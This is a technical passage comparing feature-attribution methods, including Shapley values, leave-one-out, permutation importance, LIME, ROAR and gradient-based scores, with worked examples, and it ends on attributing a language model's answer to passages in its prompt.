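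Using error as the payoff has an advantage over using the output. A source can raise a prediction in some combinations and lower it in others, so its Shapley value for the output can be zero even though it affects the prediction. With ideal predictors, adding a source never increases the error, so its contributions cannot cancel out. A Shapley value of zero then means that the source doesn't reduce the error in any combination, so its leave-one-out score is also zero.

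### Shapley values and choosing sources

The reverse does not hold, as Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, show with a chain in which X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃ and X₃ affects Y, with independent noise added at each step. If X₁ and all the noises have variance 1, the scores are:

| Source | Standalone score | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
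| X₂ | 2 | 0 | 0.83 |
| X₃ | 3 | 1 | 1.83 |

The other two features add nothing to a model that already includes X₃, but they still improve models that lack it. Raskutti and colleagues therefore advise against using the Shapley value to test whether a feature can be dropped. X₁ is a cause of Y here, but its positive Shapley value does not establish this, because a feature that is merely correlated with a cause also gets credit.

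Reyero Lobo and colleagues demonstrate this with two normally distributed features that have a correlation of 0.6. Only one of them appears in the formula for the target. In 100 repetitions with 10,000 cases each, SAGE gave the unused feature a clearly positive score. With perfect models, that feature's share would be 0.6²/2 = 18% of the total. Reyero Lobo and colleagues require such features to score zero, so Shapley values fail their requirement. The Disentangled Feature Importance of Du and colleagues also gives 18% in this example.

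*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that Shapley's axioms don't guarantee a good choice of features. Suppose the target is 2a + c, where a and c are independent fair bits, and the model receives two copies of a and one of c. The Shapley values are 0.5 for each copy of a and 0.25 for c. Keeping the two sources with the highest values leaves both copies of a and gives an error of 0.25. Dropping the source with the lowest leave-one-out score leaves c and one copy of a, which predict the target perfectly.

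## Comparison with masking, permutation and local surrogate models

Calculating Shapley values by refitting can require training thousands of models, and even leave-one-out scores need a new model for each source. Many popular methods avoid retraining by changing the inputs to a trained model. Three of the best known are occlusion, permutation importance and LIME.

### How the three methods work

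Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced occlusion for images in 2014. The method covers one patch of an image with a fixed value, such as grey, runs the model again and records how far the output for the original class falls. It then moves the patch and repeats this until it has covered every part of the image. Suppose a model gives "zebra" a probability of 0.90. If the probability drops to 0.30 when we cover the head and to 0.85 when we cover some grass, the head scores 0.60 and the grass 0.05.

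Leo Breiman proposed permutation importance for random forests in 2001, but it works with any model. We measure the model's average error on a table of cases, then shuffle one column and measure the error again. In a table of houses, for example, shuffling the floor area column gives each house the floor area of another house. The rise in error is the feature's score. Shuffling keeps the feature's distribution but breaks its link with the target and with the other features.

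LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model that imitates the original one near that case. This is called a local surrogate model. The method has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case by hiding or changing random sets of features.
2. Run the original model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original case.
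4. Fit a linear model to the outputs and use its coefficients as the scores.

Suppose a model predicts 300 for a house, 280 when we hide the floor area, 250 when we hide the location and 240 when we hide both. Occlusion scores floor area at 300 − 280 = 20 and location at 300 − 250 = 50. If LIME gives all four versions equal weight, it scores floor area at 15 and location at 45. The 15 is the average effect of floor area with the location visible (20) and hidden (10). With weights of 1 for the original, 0.5 for copies with one hidden feature and 0.1 for the copy with two, the scores are 18 and 48. LIME's scores therefore depend on how quickly the weights fall with distance from the original.

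We can sort these methods by asking whether they measure output or error, and whether they keep the trained model or refit it.

| | Keeps the trained model | Refits |
|---|---|---|
| Measures output | Occlusion, LIME | IME (2009 version) |
| Measures error | Permutation importance, CXPlain | LOCO |

IME is an early Shapley-based method. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 methods by these two choices and by how they summarise the changes. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) uses nearly the same classification, but it lists CXPlain under output even though CXPlain compares losses.

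Both choices affect the street number's score in the house-price model that adds 20 to its estimate whenever the street number is even. Occlusion with an odd number as the baseline gives the street number a score of 20 for every even-numbered house. Permutation importance gives it zero, because shuffling changes which houses get the extra 20 but not how many. Refitting gives −200 under squared loss, as we calculated earlier.

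### A copied input

Let X₁ have mean 0 and variance 1, let X₂ be a copy of it, and let the target be Y = X₁. The models f = x₁ and f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 both predict Y perfectly. If we mask X₁ with its mean, the first model always predicts 0, so its squared error rises to 1. The second predicts half the correct value, so its error rises to (1/2)² = 0.25. The table gives the scores of X₁ and X₂, in that order.

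| How we withhold the input | f = x₁ | f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refit without it | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Mask with the mean | 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Shuffle | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Redraw given the other input | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Refitting therefore describes the data, while masking with the mean describes one particular model. The masking method in the last row is an exception, because redrawing X₁ given X₂ always returns the original value.

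The data put no upper limit on the masking scores. Any formula wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂ predicts Y perfectly, and masking with the mean gives scores of w² and (1 − w)². If w = 11, the scores are 121 and 100, although Y has variance 1. One remedy is to report the range of scores over all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) credits this idea to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici. For X₁ in this example, the range starts at 0 and has no upper limit unless we restrict the weights.

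### Partly overlapping features

Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, derive formulas for features that overlap only partly (collinearity). They use a linear regression with p features. Each feature is its own independent signal of variance 1, plus Δ times the signal of every other feature. Δ = 0 gives independent features and Δ = 1 gives exact copies, but in between, Δ is smaller than the correlation. For a feature with coefficient β, the square roots of the rises in squared error are

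permutation importance = β√(2(1 + (p − 1)Δ²))

LOCO = β(1 − Δ)√(1 + c).

In the first formula, 1 + (p − 1)Δ² is the feature's variance. In the second, c is the share of the missing feature's coefficient that each remaining feature takes over when we refit. It is never more than 1/(p − 1), so LOCO is roughly β(1 − Δ). With three features and β = 1, the formulas give:

| Δ | Correlation | Permutation importance | LOCO | β(1 − Δ) |
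|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.73 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 2.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Permutation importance rises here only because mixing in the other signals increases each feature's variance. Among features with equal variance, permutation importance depends only on the coefficient.

The formula for permutation importance follows from the set-up, assuming the regression has found the true coefficients. The simplified formula for LOCO also relies on a conjecture about c. Bladen and colleagues worked out which value of c would make LOCO exactly proportional to the t-statistic (a coefficient divided by its standard error), then checked that value against simulations.

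The conjecture can in fact be proved. When we refit a linear regression without a feature, each remaining coefficient changes by β times that feature's coefficient in a regression that predicts the missing feature from the others. In this set-up, that coefficient is

c = (2Δ + (p − 2)Δ²) / (1 + 2(p − 2)Δ + (p² − 3p + 3)Δ²),

which is the conjectured value.

The simulations used 3 to 12 features and 20 to 2,000 cases, with 100 repetitions for each setting. For linear regression, the results closely matched the formulas, except that LOCO was too high when there were few cases and many features. Random forests followed the same general trends but deviated clearly, with LOCO scores that were too low when Δ was small and too high when it was large. The target was always linear, so the simulations don't show how well the formulas work for nonlinear relationships.

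### Unrealistic inputs

Masking and shuffling can create cases unlike anything in the training data. If we shuffle pregnancy status in a medical dataset, for example, some men are recorded as pregnant. Hooker and Mentch argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019; published with Zhou in 2021) that the scores then depend on how the model extrapolates.

One simulation had 2,000 cases, ten features and a linear target. Features 1 to 5 had coefficients of 1, feature 9 had a coefficient of 1.2, and features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9. With random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3 to 5, and often above feature 9. It ranked all the features correctly with linear regression, and also with random forests and neural networks when the features were independent. The misranking therefore requires both correlated features and a model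 that can behave differently away from the data.

A smaller simulation shows how this happens. The target was X₁ plus noise, and X₂ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. The data lay close to a diagonal line, but shuffling produced points all over the square, including some with a high X₁ and a low X₂, where there was no training data. A decision tree predicts the average of the training cases in the same region as the point. For these points, some trees used cases from the top end of the diagonal and others used cases from the bottom end. Changing X₂ could therefore change the forest's prediction, which gave an irrelevant feature a positive score. The problem with neural networks was different, as separately trained networks disagreed much more about points far from the data.

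Unrealistic combinations of features can produce very large errors. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with products of features to a standard dataset of Boston house values. Shuffling the feature ZN, which measures zoning for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so the model would have done better by always predicting the average. When they restricted the shuffling to realistic combinations, the increase fell to 0.72. A Shapley-based method run on the same regression relied on a prediction of −$1 million for a house worth $8,800.

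Unrestricted shuffling affected a random forest trained on the same data much less. Forests predict averages of outcomes from the training data, so their predictions stay within the range of those outcomes, while a regression that multiplies features together can predict values outside it.

Hooker and Mentch say that LIME avoids extrapolation because it examines the model close to real cases. Whether it does depends on how it makes the altered copies. For images, LIME replaces parts of the picture with default values, and a photograph with half of its regions greyed out may be unlike anything the model was trained on. Methods that stay close to real cases can also miss large effects, such as a jump in the model's output at a threshold far from every observed case.

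### Three ways to avoid unrealistic inputs

#### Conditional sampling

One solution is to draw the replacement from the feature's distribution given the other features. Borgonovo and colleagues transform every feature to a normal distribution, predict the feature of interest from the others, and shuffle the prediction errors among the cases. They then add the shuffled errors back to the predictions and undo the transformation. On Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature example, the scores for linear regression and neural networks were close to the correct values, while those for random forests were more variable.

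They prove that the new cases follow the original distribution if the rescaled features are jointly normal. Otherwise the method can fail, as it does for U and U² from the earlier discussion of redundancy. U² gives no information about the sign of U, so the best prediction of U from U² is zero and the prediction error is U itself. Shuffling the errors is then the same as shuffling U without restriction.

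The sampling method can also change a feature's score greatly. A second method from the same paper replaces features with knockoffs, artificial features that imitate the joint distribution of the real ones. It gave ZN a score of 54, compared with 0.72 for the first method.

#### Refitting

Refitting tests both models only on real cases. Instead of dropping the feature, we can shuffle it in the training data, train a new model and test it on the original data. This keeps the number of features the same, which makes the two models easier to compare statistically. Hooker and Mentch used this version with random forests that predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance but low after refitting, probably because the data also include a "feels like" temperature. They warn that someone choosing features by permutation importance might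 have kept temperature instead of the year.

#### Training with masks

We can also hide random sets of features during training, so the model learns to predict from the rest. Masked inputs then resemble its training data, and a single model can estimate the refitting score for any set of features. Covert and colleagues list INVASE, a method for selecting features, as an example of this approach. If the original model can't be changed, we can train a second model to reproduce its outputs from partly hidden inputs.

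All three solutions give both inputs a score of zero in the copied-input example if the fitted models are ideal. They remove the unrealistic cases but also the information about which copy the original model uses.

### Remove and retrain

Unrealistic inputs can also make the pixel-masking tests of attribution methods that we discussed earlier misleading. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect in a network that classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. (Giles Hooker, who wrote the paper on permutation, is a different researcher.) Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced the network's accuracy to 0.5%. A new network trained on such images reached 63.5%, so most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar inputs and not from lost information.

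Their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), therefore includes retraining:

1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the changed training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the changed test images, and repeat the training five times.

A lower accuracy counts as a better result for the attribution method. ROAR is thus a leave-one-out score for a group of pixels, but the group differs between images.

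Hooker and colleagues tested 18 versions of gradient-based methods on three image collections. The three basic methods did no better than choosing pixels at random, and often did worse. Averaging the scores from several noisy copies of an image didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of these scores, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the scores, did far better than random.

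The paper acknowledges that the retrained network is not the one the attribution method explained, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant pixel is removed. Both problems arise in our copied-input example. An attribution method that correctly identifies X₁ as the only input used by f = x₁ would get the worst possible result, because a model retrained on X₂ still predicts perfectly. ROAR tests whether a method finds information that the remaining data can't replace, which may differ from what the original model used.

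A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed area. To measure this effect, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. It classified almost 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. Their ROAD benchmark makes the mask harder to detect by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. With this change, the ranking of attribution methods depended less on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first, and the correlation between the two rankings rose from −0.01 to 0.61.

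Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that ROAD does not remove. They blurred the attribution scores before ranking the pixels. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

This is probably because blurring makes the removed pixels form connected areas. A network can use neighbouring pixels to make up for scattered gaps, but not for a large hole. When Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels from photographs of birds, a retrained network still had an accuracy of 71%. Removing one random rectangle of the same area reduced it to 28%.

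This casts doubt on ROAR's main result. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. These two methods may have done well partly because of the shape of the areas they removed. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) proposes choosing the masks without regard to the image or its class, and using the same kind of masks in training and testing. The masks then can't reveal the class, and the network is already familiar with masked images when it is tested.

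### Which question suits which method

An audit of a deployed model should test that model, not a refitted one. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its credit model relies on postcodes. A model refitted without postcodes might predict just as well from income and rent, but this wouldn't show that the deployed model ignores postcodes. Occlusion and LIME can show how individual decisions depend on the postcode, while permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on it. The bank should also check for extrapolation, as Borgonovo and colleagues do by comparing the distribution of predictions before and after shuffling. For the variable ZN, unrestricted shuffling produced many extreme predictions, which disappeared when they restricted the shuffling.

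We should refit the model without an input to learn how much predictive information it adds to the other inputs. For example, a hospital deciding whether to stop paying for a blood test needs to know how well it could predict without the test. Permutation importance could be high because the current model uses the test, even if a cheaper test provides the same information. Conditional sampling takes less computation than refitting and can replace it if the model predicts well and the redrawn values are realistic.

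## Comparison with gradient-based attribution

Masking, permutation and LIME all run the model on altered inputs, so they become slow when there are many inputs. Gradient-based methods score every input using derivatives of the model's output. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, can calculate all these derivatives in a single backward pass.

### Three gradient scores

The plain gradient for input xᵢ is the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, where f is the model's output. It measures how fast the output changes when we change xᵢ slightly.

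Gradient times input multiplies this derivative by the input's value, which gives xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain the difference in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the products are $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the capital comes from the first.

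Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

At α = 0 every input has its baseline value, and at α = 1 every input has its actual value. In practice, we replace the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). This property is called completeness, and it is the same as the efficiency axiom of Shapley values.

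A gradient measures how a small change in an input affects the output, whereas the leave-one-out score measures how the input's complete absence affects the error. To see what the size of the change does, we can first compare gradients with occlusion, which also measures output. With zero as the baseline, occlusion gives f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0), which we call removal here. Ancona and colleagues show that this is also an average gradient multiplied by the input:

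removal = xᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (at x with xᵢ replaced by αxᵢ) dα.

Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the actual input. Removal uses the average gradient as xᵢ goes from zero to its actual value while the other inputs stay at theirs. Integrated gradients uses the average gradient as all the inputs go from zero to their actual values together.

### Three functions

The table shows the results of these methods on three simple functions, with zero as the baseline. The output is 1 in every row. Where there are two inputs, both get the same score.

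| Function and input | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | Removal | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x) at x = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each | 0.5 each |
| x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each | 0.5 each |

The first function, an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, rises until x = 1 and is flat after that. It is saturated at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero. Setting x to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so removal gives an attribution of 1. Along the path from x = 0 to x = 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by the change in x, which is 2, and also gives an attribution of 1.

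In the second function, the two inputs saturate the output together. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network of this kind to show that both gradients and removal can fail. If we set either input to zero, the other still keeps the output at 1, as with the two fires. Removal therefore works when a single input saturates the output, but not when several do so together. Integrated gradients gives each input 0.5 because its path includes points where both inputs are small.

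For the third function, removing either input lowers the output to zero, so each gets a leave-one-out score of 1 and the scores add up to twice the output. Along the integrated gradients path, the gradient for x₁ is the current value of x₂, which averages 0.5.

Integrated gradients gives the right total in every row but the same scores for the second and third functions. In the second, we can remove either input without any effect, while in the third we need both. Removal distinguishes the two cases. The scores of 0.5 are also the Shapley values for the output, so Shapley values don't distinguish redundancy from synergy here either.

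Leave-one-out and integrated gradients can give different results. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give each input 0.5. They consider the choice between these two results somewhat subjective. Leave-one-out gives each input 1, because setting either to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients can therefore give an input no credit even when removing it changes the output.

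Gradient times input can also be far too large. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). At x = 11, the output is 1 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times input is 11. Removal and integrated gradients both give 1.

All these scores depend on the values of the other inputs. In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) call this misleading in integrated gradients. For the product ab with a baseline of (2, 2), the integrated gradients score of a is 3.5 at (3, 5) but 51 at (3, 100), although a is 3 both times. The score from removal changes even more, from 5 to 100, and it is correct, because replacing a's value of 3 with 2 lowers the product by 5 in the first case and by 100 in the second.

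Ancona and colleagues tested the methods on larger groups of inputs by setting n randomly chosen inputs to zero and comparing the change in output with the sum of those inputs' scores. They prove that none of these methods can match the change for every n unless the model behaves linearly. In that case, gradient times input, integrated gradients and removal all agree. In their experiments, removal was exact for single inputs but became less accurate as n grew, and integrated gradients was more accurate for large groups. On one digit classifier, deleting the pixels ranked highest by removal at first lowered the output faster than deleting those ranked highest by integrated gradients, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking had lowered it more.

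### Bringing in the true outcome

So far we have measured only the model's output. Suppose a model predicts house prices in thousands and adds 0.5 for every square metre of garden. It predicts 340 for a house with a 100-square-metre garden, but the house sells for 300. The gradient for garden size is 0.5, and the other three scores are all 50.

Without the garden, the prediction would be 290 and the absolute error would fall from 40 to 10. The leave-one-out score is therefore −30, because including the garden moved the prediction further from the sale price. If the house had sold for 350, removing the garden would have raised the error from 10 to 60, and the score would have been 50. The gradient scores are the same in both cases because they don't depend on the sale price. We can therefore calculate them before we know that price, but we can't use them to determine whether an input made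 the prediction more accurate.

We can include the outcome by taking the gradient of the loss instead of the output. Under squared loss, the derivative for garden size is 2 × (340 − 300) × 0.5 = 40. It is positive, so a slightly smaller garden would reduce the loss, which agrees with the sign of the leave-one-out score.

### Gradients as estimates of removal

A Taylor expansion shows how closely a gradient approximates removal. Write L(x) for the loss when the input has value x. Setting the input to zero changes the loss by

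L(0) − L(x) = −x L′(x) + ½x² L″(x) − …

The first term is the gradient times the change in the input, and L″ is the curvature, which measures how fast the gradient itself changes. For the garden, L′ is 40 and L″ is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, so the change is

−100 × 40 + ½ × 100² × 0.5 = −4,000 + 2,500 = −1,500.

This matches the direct calculation, 10² − 40² = −1,500. The gradient alone gives −4,000, which has the right sign but is much too large in magnitude. The gradient is more accurate for small changes. If we remove only 10 square metres, it predicts −400 and the true change is −375.

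The same expansion applies to the output, and *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient times input as the first-order estimate of the effect of setting an input to zero. When a source consists of several inputs, the remaining terms include interactions between them as well as curvature. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the first-order estimate is that setting both inputs to zero lowers the output by 1 + 1 = 2. The actual drop is 1, because the interaction term subtracts 1.

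Adding more terms to the Taylor expansion doesn't always help. For min(1, x) at x = 2, every derivative is zero, so the expansion predicts no change however many terms it has. Many neural networks consist of linear pieces joined at such corners, and the gradient contains no information about what happens beyond the next corner.

Log loss causes a similar problem when a model is confident. Suppose a classifier gives the right answer a probability of 99%, and removing an input lowers the log odds by 6. The probability then falls to about 20% and the loss rises from 0.01 to 1.62. But the derivative of the loss with respect to the log odds is only −0.01 before the removal, so the gradient gives an estimated rise of 0.06. This estimate of the input's contribution is about 27 times too small, even if the log odds are a linear function of the input.

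#### Evidence from pruning

Research on pruning, which makes networks smaller by removing units, has tested how well gradients predict the effect of removal on the loss. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate the squared change in loss from removing each unit of three image classifiers. They then set each unit to zero in turn and measured the actual change. The rank correlations between the estimates and the measurements were 0.965, 0.999 and 0.932.

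These results depend on where in the network one takes the derivative. In a smaller network, moving this point from just after a normalisation layer to just before it lowered the correlation from 0.924 to 0.295. This is probably because normalisation cancels small changes in a unit's scale, so the gradient can be close to zero even when removing the unit matters.

Removing units also makes the estimates outdated. Molchanov and colleagues got an error rate of 25.3% when they removed 10,000 units in one step and then retrained the network, and 24.6% when they removed units gradually and recalculated the estimates. Because they square the change in loss, their score can't separate useful units from harmful ones, although they note that removing some units lowers the loss. A gradient-based estimate of the leave-one-out score would have to keep the sign of that change.

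Averaging signed gradients over many cases is also a problem for weights, because training adjusts them until the average gradient of the loss with respect to them is close to zero. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) therefore describes a version that drops the gradient term and keeps only the curvature. Gradients with respect to the inputs don't have to average to zero, because training doesn't adjust the inputs.

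### A comparison on chest X-rays

Aghilar and colleagues compared gradient methods with Stochastic Hi-Fi, their method based on masked losses, on 880 chest X-rays with boxes marking the signs of disease. They divided each image into 196 patches and sampled 1,000 sets of patches to mask. They included Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the features in a late layer of an image network and combines them into a coarse heat map. They used a random map as a control.

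The comparison used three measures. Pointing accuracy is the share of images in which the highest-scoring point lies inside the box. Overlap compares the highest-scoring area with the whole box. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's output as pixels are removed from most to least important. A low score is good, because removing important pixels should make the output fall quickly (*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, 2024).

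| Method | Pointing accuracy (higher is better) | Overlap (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.268 | 0.142 | 0.332 |
| Plain gradient | 0.433 | 0.145 | 0.315 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.335 | 0.114 | 0.294 |
| Stochastic Hi-Fi | 0.286 | 0.134 | 0.269 |
| Random map | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.309 |

Stochastic Hi-Fi had the best deletion score, and Aghilar and colleagues emphasise its improvement of 0.063 over Grad-CAM. But the random map also beat Grad-CAM, so this comparison makes the improvement look larger than it is. Stochastic Hi-Fi beat the random map by 0.040, and integrated gradients beat it by 0.015. Stochastic Hi-Fi also had an advantage in the deletion test because it calculates its scores by masking parts of the image, which is similar to what the test does.

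Aghilar and colleagues report no significant difference in pointing accuracy between Stochastic Hi-Fi and Grad-CAM. However, the plain gradient did much better than both, and Grad-CAM was the weakest method apart from the random map. The boxes show where doctors saw disease, so a method can also miss them because the model relied on something else.

One might conclude that Grad-CAM identifies what the model uses less well than chance. That is possible, but its pointing accuracy was nine times that of the random map, so its maps do contain information about the disease. There are two other plausible explanations:

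- Random maps usually remove scattered pixels, which may disrupt the image itself, as in the earlier masking tests. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the replacement values that remove information most effectively also make images unlike the training data sooner.
- The evidence may be redundant. If several parts of the lungs show the same signs, removing one of them leaves the others, while random deletion damages them all.

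*AgroVisNet* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that identifies plant diseases from photographs of leaves. In a deletion test on 200 images, Grad-CAM and a variant of it did worse than random deletion, scoring 0.356 and 0.340 against 0.225 (lower is better). The paper attributes this to redundancy, because the signs of disease cover most of the leaf. In the reverse test, which adds the most important pixels first, both methods did better than random, scoring 0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902 (higher is better).

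Neither study can separate redundancy from the effect of unfamiliar images. A fairer control would be a random map with connected areas of the same size and shape as the map being tested. At a minimum, researchers should report how a random map performs. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that common tests of this kind often fail to distinguish real maps from random ones, and a ranking of methods means little when that happens.

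### Dependence between inputs

Gradient methods, like masking with a fixed value, describe the trained model. In the copied-input example with f = x₁, they therefore all give X₂ a score of zero, although X₂ carries the same information as X₁.

Integrated gradients can miss the effect that one input has through another. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) consider models that use gene activity. If a model uses only a gene directly, integrated gradients may give the gene a high score but give a low score to the protein that controls it. Their version of the method changes the integration path so that the protein also gets credit for its effect on the gene. On simulated data, it was about as accurate as Shapley values that account for causes, and took minutes instead of hours. The user must supply a map of which inputs affect which, and an input that the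 model ignores can get a positive score.

### Cost and access

The table shows what each method needs to score p inputs for one case.

| Method | Computation | Access to the model | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient times input | one forward and one backward pass | internal weights | not needed |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 such calculations | internal weights | not needed |
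| Removal (change in output) | p + 1 runs | outputs only | not needed |
| Leave-one-out score by masking | p + 1 runs | outputs only | needed |
| Leave-one-out score by refitting | p + 1 trained models | training data and procedure | needed |

For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, removing one pixel at a time takes 50,177 runs of the model, while a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. Removing one of 196 patches at a time takes only 197 runs, about as much computation as integrated gradients. The speed advantage of gradients therefore depends on how finely we divide the input.

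Gradients are unavailable if a company provides only its model's outputs. They are also useless for random forests, whose output is constant between thresholds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Masking works in both cases. In Schwab and Karlen's tests, the plain gradient and integrated gradients consistently did worse than CXPlain, although those tests favoured methods based on masking.

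When there are too many inputs to remove one by one, we can use gradients of the loss to make a shortlist, then calculate leave-one-out scores for only those inputs. The shortlist can miss inputs that matter, particularly when the model is confident, so it is worth also removing a random sample of the low-ranked inputs. The next section describes gradient-based estimates for passages of text.

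## Tracing a language model's answer to the passages it was given

Language models often answer questions using text in their prompts, such as search results or company reports. The sources are the passages of that text, which can be single sentences or whole documents. To withhold a passage, we delete it from the prompt and run the same model again without retraining it.

### Surprise instead of error

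A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of a passage as

score = ln p(answer | question, all passages) − ln p(answer | question, all passages except this one).

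After deleting a passage, we don't have the model write a new answer, but calculate how likely it would be to write the answer it gave when every passage was present.

This resembles the score under log loss, except that the model's own answer replaces the true outcome. The "error" therefore measures how improbable that answer is under the model, not how far it is from the truth. Suppose we ask when a bridge opened. The prompt contains a newspaper article that misprints the year as 1978 and an official record that gives the correct year, 1987.

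| Prompt | Probability of "1978" | Probability of "1987" |
|---|---|---|
| Both passages | 70% | 25% |
| Without the article | 2% | 95% |
| Without the record | 95% | 1% |

The model answers 1978. For that answer, the article scores ln(0.70/0.02) ≈ 3.6 and the record scores ln(0.70/0.95) ≈ −0.3. Both signs change if we use the true year instead, for which the article scores ln(0.25/0.95) ≈ −1.3 and the record scores ln(0.25/0.01) ≈ 3.2.

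In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) use the term "contributive attribution" for the search for passages that led to an answer. Corroborative attribution is the search for passages that support the answer, as a citation should. The article led to the answer 1978 and also supports it. But if the model had misread a correct article, the article would have contributed to the answer without supporting it.

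We can also score a single sentence of an answer by its probability given the sentences before it, but this can hide a passage's indirect influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, so deleting the passage with the birth date may barely change the probability of the second.

Deleting a passage can also change the meaning of what remains. In another of their examples, the first sentence is about John, who lives in Boston, the second is about Charlie, who lives in New York, and the third begins with "He". If we delete the sentence about Charlie, "He" refers to John instead.

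### Two passages with the same fact

Suppose two passages contain the correct year. The model gives that year a probability of 98% with both passages, 97% with either one alone and 10% with neither. Each passage scores ln(0.98/0.97) ≈ 0.01 because the other can replace it, as with any redundant pair. Deleting both gives ln(0.98/0.10) ≈ 2.28.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a fact needed to answer a question appears in more than one place in long documents with charts and tables. For 19.5% of the questions in one standard dataset, a needed fact also appeared outside the place marked as evidence in the dataset. Such copies were much more common in financial reports (14 of 26 questions) than in tutorial slides (4%). Claude, an AI model, labelled the copies, and two people who checked a sample found that its errors were mostly missed copies.

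Yuan and colleagues then took questions that a model had answered correctly and masked the marked evidence. Where the document contained a copy of that evidence, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they masked every known copy, only 20% to 53% stayed correct. Each model had 25 to 32 such questions, a small sample, but the gap was large for all four models.

Masking all the copies together is therefore the better test of whether an answer depends on a fact. When the copies were found automatically, this closed 78% of the gap. *MaxShapley* (2025) describes a method that splits the credit between sources instead. It breaks an answer into key points, uses a language model to rate how well each source supports each point, and calculates Shapley values from the ratings. Two equally good copies get equal credit, but the ratings measure how well a source supports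 the answer, not whether it influenced the model.

### Reducing the cost

Scoring N passages requires N + 1 runs of the model, which can take far more computation than generating the answer did. Liu and colleagues combine several ways to reduce that computation.

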